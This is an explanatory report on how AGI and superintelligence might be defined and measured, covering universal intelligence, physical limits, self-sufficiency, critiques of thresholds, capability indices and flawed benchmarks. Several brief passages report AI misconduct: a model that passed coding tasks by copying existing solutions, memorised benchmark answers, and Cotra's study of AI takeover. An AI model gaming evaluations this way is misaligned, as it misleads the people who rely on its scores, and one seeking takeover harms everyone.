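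Their proofs use languages that nobody would choose, which they call unnatural. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to define natural languages, so the obvious remedy of allowing only those isn't available. One attempt looked for the languages that other languages can imitate with the shortest programs, but the calculation has no stable answer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes another remedy, making AIXI explore more. This helps the agent recover from a bad start, but it doesn't settle which language should set the scores. One version also requires the agent to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

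Leike and Hutter's result doesn't make the measure useless, because every comparison has a definite answer once the language is fixed. But choosing a language plays the same role as choosing Majumdar's mixture of tasks, and any agent's rank depends on that choice. A maximum was attractive because it seemed to need no such choice, and universal intelligence still requires one.

### What a practical test can recover

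Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test that people could run. They replaced *K* with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate, and gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. They chose environments that respond immediately and separate good agents from bad ones. The test adjusts its difficulty to the person, animal or machine taking it. Testers can stop it at any time and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

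Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, kept closer to the original formula. They generated random programs in a language with eight symbols, discarded those that ran too long, and used the rest as environments. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so the environments did not need separate weights. They ran most agents on 10,000 samples. After long periods of learning, the agents ranked in the expected order, from a random agent, which scored zero, through increasingly sophisticated learners to a scaled-down AIXI. With less time to learn, the scaled-down AIXI lost its lead. Minor changes to the language had little effect on the results, but they tested only variants of one language.

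Tests of this kind can rank agents without a comparison group of humans, but only for one stated language. They can't measure the distance to the maximum, because nobody knows AIXI's score. They may also rank people oddly. In a related test by other researchers, humans did no better than a simple learning program. Legg and Veness suspect that the test's random patterns suited machines, and Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether human intelligence would score especially high, since it is specialized for human senses. Such a result may be right about those environments, but it is of little help in judging how well AI does what most people want it to do. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test among the many proposed tests of general intelligence and notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

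### What physics allows

Physics offers a maximum that doesn't depend on a programming language. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information takes at least this much energy:

$$E_{\min} = k_B\,T \ln 2$$

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A data center that draws one gigawatt uses a billion joules a second, so it can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

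Present hardware is far below that bound. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers. A gigawatt would run about 1.4 million of them, ignoring cooling. If each calculation had to erase 1,000 bits, which is only a guess, the bound would allow about 240,000 times as many calculations as these chips can do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year over the long run. If computing per joule improved at the same rate, hardware would reach the bound in about 30 years. Assuming 100 bits instead would add less than six years.

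The bound applies only to erasing information, so a computer that kept all its intermediate results and could run backwards might in principle use less energy. Running the chips colder lowers the minimum, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as this saves.

More importantly, a better program can do more with the same computation, so a limit on computation is not a limit on intelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year as methods improve. Ten years at that rate would let one gigawatt do what now takes about 59,000 gigawatts. This can't continue forever, because every task must need some minimum amount of computing, but for most tasks nobody knows the minimum.

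Extra computing power can also help very little. If each added delivery stop doubles the time needed to solve a planning problem exactly, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more stops in the same time. Approximate answers are often good enough, and a clever method may find one quickly, so even here hardware speed doesn't determine what the system can achieve.

Genewein and colleagues list other limits. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a message between computers on opposite sides of the Earth takes at least about 67 milliseconds. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, unless someone can simulate the patients accurately enough. Measurements are never perfectly precise, and some mathematical questions can't be answered by any procedure. But knowing these limits doesn't make it easy to predict whether a machine could cure ageing or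 simulate a whole human brain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for a related end point, at which a civilization has come close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. Reaching it would require the factories, power stations and spacecraft that the civilization's knowledge made possible, as well as the knowledge itself. The idea is useful for thinking about the distant future but hard to use as a test, because nobody can compare present technology with inventions nobody has thought of. Fifty years without progress could mean that people had reached the limit or that they had run out of good ideas. On a much smaller scale, scores on ARC-AGI-1 hardly moved for five years, then rose sharply when developers changed their methods.

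### How far above human level?

Superintelligence, which lies between human ability and the physical limits, is a more practical target. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest, but doesn't specify by how much. Genewein and colleagues define it more specifically as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, while taking at most a tenth of the time. This is a much higher bar than the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, which requires a system to outperform every individual person.

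The imagined experts may use only the technology of 2010. Otherwise, with enough time, they could build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem, which would defeat the purpose of the definition. Fixing the date also keeps the standard from rising as tools improve.

Genewein and colleagues also consider defining superintelligence as the point at which a system does as well alone as with the help of a large group of humans. This would be easier to test, since researchers could compare the two. But the standard could be far harder to meet, because people who use AI become more capable too. Human judgement might also remain useful for deciding which results are worth having, however intelligent the system was. Genewein and colleagues keep the comparison with experts as their definition.

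Nobody can recruit 20,000 experts for ten years as a control group, so the nearest substitute is a problem that a whole field has tried and failed to solve. In September 2026 AGI Society reported that OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that the proof still needed independent scrutiny. If the proof holds, it is strong evidence of superintelligent ability in mathematics, but superintelligence requires similar results in virtually every field. Counting only the successes would be misleading, since experts solve old problems too. A fairer test would fix a list of problems in advance. Suppose specialists typically solve 10 out of 50 well-known open problems in a decade. A system that solved more than 10 of them in a year, across many fields and without much human help, would be performing at about the level Genewein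 and colleagues describe.

### AI that could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed self-sufficiency as a different milestone in early 2026 because she thought the term AGI had become too vague. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips the systems run on, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that maintain that industry. Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

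Such a population would first have to keep the power on and repair its buildings. To grow, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. In the longer run it would have to replace materials that ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from its own factories, and protect itself from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science well beyond what people know now.

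The cut-off for self-sufficiency is one equally good replacement for each machine. If 1,000 robots build 900 such replacements before they wear out, and each later generation builds replacements at the same rate, about 350 robots are left after ten generations and eventually there are none. If they build 1,100 instead, there are about 2,600 after ten generations. This cut-off follows from arithmetic, unlike the 50th percentile or "most" tasks, which people have to choose.

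The milestone depends on adoption as well as capability. If AI could run power stations but people still ran all of them, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, so the milestone reveals an important disagreement with anyone who expects a much longer delay. She thought a self-sufficient population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

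Removing people from part of the system and watching what happens would provide direct evidence, but stockpiles can make the system look more self-sufficient than it is. A data center with 100,000 chips, of which 5 per cent fail each year, needs 5,000 new ones a year. With 20,000 spares, it could run for four years without any human help, even if machines could not make chips. The trial would have to outlast the stockpile, or auditors would have to trace every supply back to the mine and record whether a person or a machine does each step.

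One useful measure would be the hours of human work behind each new chip, including the work of people who make the chipmaking machines. A fall from hundreds of hours to a few minutes would be strong evidence of progress but not proof, because the remaining minutes might be the work of the one engineer who can repair a vital machine. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody is sure whether the people who remain could be replaced.

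A self-sufficient population of machines would not necessarily be near the limits of what machines could do. Bacteria have sustained and copied themselves for billions of years without being intelligent. A system could also outthink every human organization and still depend on people to repair its hardware.

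## The case against any single threshold

Human parity, full marks on a test, the ability to do all paid work and the limits of physics each define a point at which AI would have reached its full potential. Some researchers think there is no such point. Some of them deny that general intelligence exists. Others say that calling something intelligent is partly a value judgement, which no measurement can settle. Still others expect little to happen when AI crosses any agreed threshold. These arguments are independent, so one can fail without weakening the others.

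### Does general intelligence exist?

"There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. She argues that different problems need different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. Young children's minds change fast, which makes them quick learners but poor long-term planners. Gopnik expects machines to face similar trade-offs. On this view, asking when AI will become generally intelligent makes little sense without specifying which problems it needs to solve.

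Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that human intelligence is not general either. He says it is highly specialized, and that people think it is general only because they can't picture the problems they are unable to solve. Simple counting supports part of this. Suppose a task has ten yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no answer. The inputs can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2 to the power of 1,024 possible rules for giving the answer. A mind that could store only 1,000 bits about the rule could represent at most about one in 17 million of them. Each extra input doubles the number of combinations, so a larger memory soon becomes too small as well. Any finite mind can therefore do only a tiny fraction of the tasks that are logically possible.

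Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are extremely general. The counting example supports him, because nearly all of those rules are patternless lists that nobody has any reason to learn. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, defends generality much as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did in 2023. He also points out that earlier landmark systems each did only the job their engineers had trained them for. Sloan concludes that AGI has arrived, but that nobody will ever know exactly when.

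Psychologists' evidence for general intelligence is that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Many researchers attribute this to a common factor called *g*. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan disagrees, because he thinks intelligence tests mostly capture what a culture values at the time. Schoolchildren now pass calculus exams that almost no one could have passed a few hundred years ago, which Lupyan attributes to accumulated knowledge and changed priorities rather than cleverer children. The pattern is well established in people, but its cause is still disputed, and GPT-5's uneven scores show that it need not hold for machines.

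Gopnik's trade-offs show that no single design is best at everything, but some systems are still broader than others. A language model that translates, writes code and answers history questions is broader than a Go program. Machines may also escape some of the trade-offs, because a company could run one copy set up to explore and another set up to plan, which a child cannot do. The denial of general intelligence is strongest against anyone who treats it as one quantity with a natural maximum. It has little force against a stated list of tasks, because a system can match people on the list whether or not one property explains all the results.

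### Description and praise

Two critics can agree about every brushstroke of a painting and still disagree about whether it is art, because calling something art is partly a way of praising it. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts like art "essentially contested". He found them in politics, art and morality, and argued that competent people will dispute them endlessly, however much evidence they share.

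In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" has several of the same features. It is a term of approval, it has many parts, and rival groups use it while knowing that others reject their usage. He cites the 2023 quarrel over whether GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. People largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. If the comparison with art is right, better evidence about what AI can do will not alone end such quarrels.

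Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that "intelligence" meets all of Gallie's conditions. One of them is that the rival groups accept a shared example of the concept. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but LeCun rejects even that as an example of general intelligence.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that make it harder for a research field to set good goals, and argue that talk of AGI worsens all of them. In one trap, people who want different things seem to agree because they use the same word. In another, researchers treat a choice about values as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals. If it needs a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

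That replacement is at least as open to dispute as AGI, because people disagree about what benefits them and whose benefit comes first. An ambitious common goal also has some merit. Early users of the term AGI adopted it because they thought the field had become too focused on single tasks. But Joanna Bryson points out that some of the narrow projects they looked down on, including game-playing programs, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

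Companies sometimes use the term "AGI" in a way that fits Gallie's account better than it fits any measurement. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. When they pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, though he thought it did.

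### Judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones accepts that no definition of AGI will prove to be the true one, and asks instead which could settle a public dispute. He marks each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people would agree on the result of the test it implies;
- whether it requires breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing how a system performs;
- whether it is clear about how far a system must act on its own;
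- whether it specifies the comparison group or other standard;
- whether results stay comparable over time.

| Definition | Agreed result | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than humans at many tasks" | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of AGI | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
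| Scorecard of ten abilities | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | high | high | partial | high | partial |

Aguilera Briones refuses to add up the marks because a total would hide how the definitions differ. The popular definition in the top row does worst because it doesn't specify which human to compare AI with and lets whoever makes the claim choose the tasks. He tested all five definitions on a typical argument for AGI's arrival, that current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the popular definition could confirm the claim. The scorecard also compares AI with a well-educated adult, but it requires a match on every ability.

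He then asks who wrote each definition, who gains from the result, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. OpenAI wrote its own charter and has not disclosed how it would revise the definition. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a public competition and publishes each version of its tests, although the same people still design them. Readers have reason to be wary of a definition whose author profits when a system passes, as they would be of a safety standard written by the company it regulates, though the author's interest doesn't make the definition false.

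Who writes a definition matters most to countries that use definitions written elsewhere. Aguilera Briones notes that the nineteen countries in a Latin American AI index receive about 1.12 per cent of world investment in AI but produce about 6.6 per cent of world output. He thinks such countries needn't write their own standards, but should be able to examine imported ones and refuse changes to them.

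The framework comes from a June 2026 preprint by a single author, Aguilera Briones, who devised the criteria, chose the definitions and gave the marks. He acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same marks. At least one looks doubtful, because he rates the scorecard high on whether competent people would agree on its result, yet Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different testers may get different totals.

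The framework also reflects its author's values, as he concedes, and its adoption would help his wider research programme. He responds that it judges definitions, not AI systems, and that anyone can contest the criteria. Being open to challenge doesn't make the marks reliable.

### Would anything happen at the line?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as a goal because its explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the weapon quickly affected the war. They argue that AGI will have no such clear moment of success and no such immediate effect. When OpenAI released o3 that spring, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the two sides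 had different kinds of work in mind. A system like o3 could be impressive at tasks where mistakes matter little but useless at tasks it had to do without supervision.

They expect little to happen at once because an ability affects the economy only after people have built products around it, trained staff, reorganized companies and changed laws. The Industrial Revolution transformed the economy through growth that averaged below 3 per cent a year but continued for decades. They apply the same reasoning to rivalry between countries. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones, and thought such a lead would matter far less than how well each country used AI.

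In their argument about danger, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it receives, such as proving a theorem. Power is the system's ability to change its surroundings, for instance by ordering materials or directing experiments, and it depends on the access people grant. They therefore deny that people would automatically lose control at any particular level of capability.

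People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition has to describe the system, and effects also depend on the world around it. For example, however able an AI was, it couldn't do a medical researcher's whole job, because nobody would let it run large medical experiments on people. If the definition refers to test scores, developers can aim at the tests, and if it refers to how the system works inside, researchers struggle to observe that. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can only meaningfully recognize AGI in retrospect.

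The effects of existing AI are some evidence for this view. Benjamin Recht, Amelia Hardy and José Hernández-Orallo told Science News in 2025 that AI had already changed society in major ways, though there was no consensus that it had reached AGI. Scientists were using it to design molecules, and chatbots had disrupted how schools and universities assess students.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to the argument in 2026, but they don't mean that AI is unimportant. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out their framework and counts electricity as "normal". In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan expects a transformation perhaps on that scale, but over decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), he told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that jobs would become radically different,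 but that no company's laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In their newest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat the obstacles as something people can remove. The statement, from November 2026, also announced a research organization called STABL. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to set the pace more than progress in AI does. For example, AI might discover medicines faster while clinical trials still take years. They say the next step is to ask whether the trials could be made quicker too.

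The argument has an acknowledged exception if AI could improve itself, with each version building a better one, because progress in AI methods might then speed up without limit. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for this but noted that AGI and self-improvement could arrive separately, so no definition of AGI would serve as a warning sign of self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that some industry leaders think machines have begun to accelerate their own evolution, and quotes Hassabis on "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

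Kapoor and colleagues tested part of that idea by having AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this in *At a glance* as early evidence from two case studies, which is too little to rule out faster progress elsewhere. If self-improvement did cause a sudden change, the threshold worth dating would be the automation of AI research, not AGI.

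*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. Narayanan himself describes a foreseeable future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI, and the post argues that such systems would be hard not to call AGI, or something close to it. Narayanan could accept this point without changing his argument, which is about whether the moment of AGI's arrival matters.

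The argument from slow adoption is weaker for harm. Narayanan applies it to bad effects as well as good ones, but a criminal with a capable model doesn't have to retrain an industry before causing harm. For that kind of risk, the claim that nothing happens at a threshold depends on people controlling what a system can access and who can use it. A particular dangerous ability could therefore deserve its own threshold even if AGI does not.

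### What an arbitrary line is good for

Bets, contracts and laws often need a yes-or-no test for AGI. Someone forecasting when AGI will arrive has to say what would count, and a payment triggered by AGI has to fall due on a particular day. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible", so whoever drafts one has to choose a definition.

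A threshold needn't match a natural boundary. In many countries people legally become adults at 18, although their brains don't change suddenly at that age. The rule works because anyone can check a birthday and most people accept that 18 is a convention. Countries also use different ages for driving, voting and retirement, because one age would not suit every purpose.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for deliberately replacing a vague everyday idea with a more exact one. Zoologists did this with "fish", which once included whales. Carnap wanted the new concept to resemble the old one, to be exact and fruitful, and to be as simple as those requirements allow. A fruitful concept, for him, supports useful generalizations. A zoologist can infer much more about an animal's body from knowing that it is a fish in the modern sense than from knowing only that it lives in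 water.

The term AGI is weakest on fruitfulness. Anyone can make the term exact by naming a test and a pass mark. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that little else changes at that threshold, people learn hardly anything beyond the test result when a system crosses it. An exact definition could still serve a contract or a bet, which needs only a result that both sides accept, but it would be a poor basis for planning an economy.

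Aguilera Briones, who takes the idea of explication from Carnap, also argues that the right criteria depend on their purpose. He built his for settling disputes and says that forecasting or early warning would call for different priorities. A threshold meant to trigger safety measures should come early and tolerate false alarms, while one that ends a valuable contract should come only when the evidence is hard to dispute. One threshold can't serve both purposes well. This is a better argument against a single threshold than against thresholds in general.

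### Grades instead of a finish line

Another response is to report how far AI has come and leave out the finish line. The research organization Epoch AI does this with a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It borrows a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

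$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the ability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Fitting the formula to all the available scores at once gives estimates of these values. The model's score on the index is its *C*, rescaled.

In an invented example, an easier benchmark has a difficulty of 110 and a harder one 130, and *a* is 0.1 for both. A model that scores 88 per cent on the easier benchmark has an ability of about 130, and one that scores 73 per cent on the harder benchmark has an ability of about 140. The second model ranks higher even though its score is lower and the two models never took the same test. Epoch can therefore keep comparing models after an old benchmark is saturated, as long as harder ones exist and enough models have taken more than one benchmark.

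The index loses each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses. A model with an ability of 120 should score 73 per cent on the easier benchmark and 27 per cent on the harder one. A model that scores 50 per cent on both also fits best at 120, so the index rates two different systems as equal. It covers only what the chosen benchmarks test, and it assumes that one underlying ability drives the scores, which is close to what Gopnik denies. *C* has no maximum, and its zero point is as arbitrary as that of the Celsius scale. The index can show which model is ahead and how fast the leaders are improving, but no value on it means that AI has reached its full potential.

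The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses a profile of ratings instead of a single number. Its trial AI Capability Indicators rate AI from level 1 to level 5 on nine scales, including language, creativity, vision and manipulation. Different experts wrote the different scales. On the language scale, a keyword search engine is at level 1. A system at level 5 would grasp tone and humour, learn any language from little data and keep learning throughout its life. The ratings below are for systems from about the time of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so they are a poor guide to AI in 2026.

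| Scale | Rating | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Language | about 3 | reasoning, learning and subtle nuance |
| Social interaction | 2 (ChatGPT 4o) | a body, a sense of identity and good social perception |
| Problem solving | 3 for understanding everyday wording, 1 for the kinds of problem solved | common sense and flexibility with new problems |
| Creativity | up to 3 | work that advances human thought, and judgement of its own output |

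Even on a single scale, systems with different strengths can get the same rating. The OECD puts Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction, the same as ChatGPT 4o. AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems, while ChatGPT has a strong social memory and no body. The levels also only give an order, so they don't show whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. The OECD expects some levels to shift when researchers make the underlying tests harder, so a system's rating could change even if the system stays the same.

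Someone could still turn the indicators into a single threshold by requiring level 5 on all nine scales. That would bring back the old disputes, since the top social level would exclude any system without a body, however well it reasoned. The scales are more useful for particular decisions. A school choosing an AI tutor might require level 4 for language and level 3 for social interaction, and ignore the scale for handling objects.

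## Whether the tests measure what they are said to measure

A school that picks an AI tutor by its language rating assumes that the rating reflects how well the tutor uses language. Pass marks, scorecards and indexes all depend on the same kind of assumption. If a test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is said to measure, a system can reach the threshold without having that ability.

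Suppose a teacher gives two pupils a page of arithmetic word problems. One pupil reads English slowly, so she scores 30 per cent although she could do every sum. The other scores 95 per cent because his brother sat the same paper last year and told him the answers. Neither score shows how well the pupil does arithmetic. The teacher can find this out by giving both pupils new sums with no story around them.

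Reasoning is harder to check than arithmetic because it is what psychologists call a construct, a quality that cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be. Researchers can gather only indirect evidence that a test measures a construct, for example by checking whether its results agree with those of other tests of the same construct.

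### What reviewers found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts read the papers that remained after an initial 46,114 were screened. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested.

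One of Bean and colleagues' examples is GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of maths at that level, but they want its designers to explain how far it also tests logical reasoning. Models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests that some had been trained on the originals.

A test can be good even if its designers never argued that it was, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues recorded what the papers contained and didn't run the benchmarks. Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately when they read the same papers.

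In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used 53 models and 56 benchmarks to check whether tests measure the abilities they are said to measure. If they do, two tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). But a model's rank on knowledge tests predicted its rank on reasoning tests about as well as one reasoning test predicted another.

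Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, two benchmarks agreed more if they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than if they shared a subject. The estimated effect was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject.

High agreement doesn't prove that two tests measure the same thing. Taller children tend to weigh more, but a tape measure doesn't measure weight. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of a general ability that might raise a model's scores on everything. Their evidence about single tests is easier to interpret. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, models read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and have to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlate more closely with scores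 on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias.

### Faulty questions and answer keys

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software. A system reads a description of the problem, changes the code, and passes if its change satisfies automatic checks it can't see. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had serious flaws. The checks for one problem require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

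Those 82 problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. A system that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so most of the apparent room for improvement came from faults in the test.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that automated review marked 200 tasks as broken and human engineers marked 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable.

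Even by the lower of OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, or 72.6 per cent of the set. A score of 80.3 per cent must therefore include passes on at least 56 broken tasks. Some of these passes occurred because the checks were so loose that an incomplete solution could pass. Faulty tests can make a system look better or worse than it is.

Mathematics has clearer answers than software, but its tests contain errors too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency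 Digital Applied, reports that scores rose across the board and the order of the models stayed broadly the same.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to look for such faults on a much larger scale. The agent inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7 per cent. The rate was 13.2 per cent for mathematics and over 40 per cent for medicine and safety. Without the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line.

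The agent also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently, and it had found 14 of them. Only 58 per cent of its findings matched one of those faults, though some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. The 25.7 per cent figure is best read as a rough estimate.

### Answers seen before the test

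Many language models have already seen some of the answers to the tests they take, because developers train them on huge amounts of public text and code. In the February audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified problem. Each model could reproduce the original programmer's solution or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Given only a problem's identification code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the solution, including the line numbers.

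OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required an option called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced the option. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. A rise of that size can't show that models had become better programmers, though this doesn't prove that memory caused it.

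FrontierMath offers a way to check for leaks because OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, can see some of the problems, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports results for Tier 4, the hardest part, where OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the problems OpenAI couldn't see. If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. With so few problems the gap could easily be chance, but the check gives no sign of cheating.

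### Aiming at the score

If a city pays its schools by exam results, teachers will spend more time on exam technique and less on anything the exam leaves out. Results will improve faster than education does. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks, which give developers an explicit target to optimize.

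According to Hyrax (2026), a company blog, the coding-software maker Cursor examined how Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had passed tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding test. In 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had found the existing solution on the web or in the project's history instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions in this way.

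Cursor's figures also show that a model may copy an answer it could have found itself. Opus 4.8 looked up solutions to about 55 per cent of all the tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when it had to work alone, so it could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks it had looked up.

Developers can also tailor a system to a test without copying anything. The Duke University researchers, for example, tuned their harness for ARC-AGI-3 to games they had seen, and it didn't help on an unfamiliar one. Bean and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem, in which many teams work on one benchmark for years and the methods that suit it survive, even if every team acts in good faith.

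### When scores reach the top

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent, by GPT-6 Astra, fourteen months later. The first figure comes from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (September 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an early record by GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the latest score as a rounded 98 per cent, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog, gives it as 97.6 per cent, or 40 of the 41 private problems.

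| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (July 2025) | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 88% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | corrected |

Some of the rise came from correcting the problems, but most of it must reflect better mathematics. The problems take researchers hours or days. But like any saturated test, Tier 4 can't show how close Astra is to the limits of mathematical ability.

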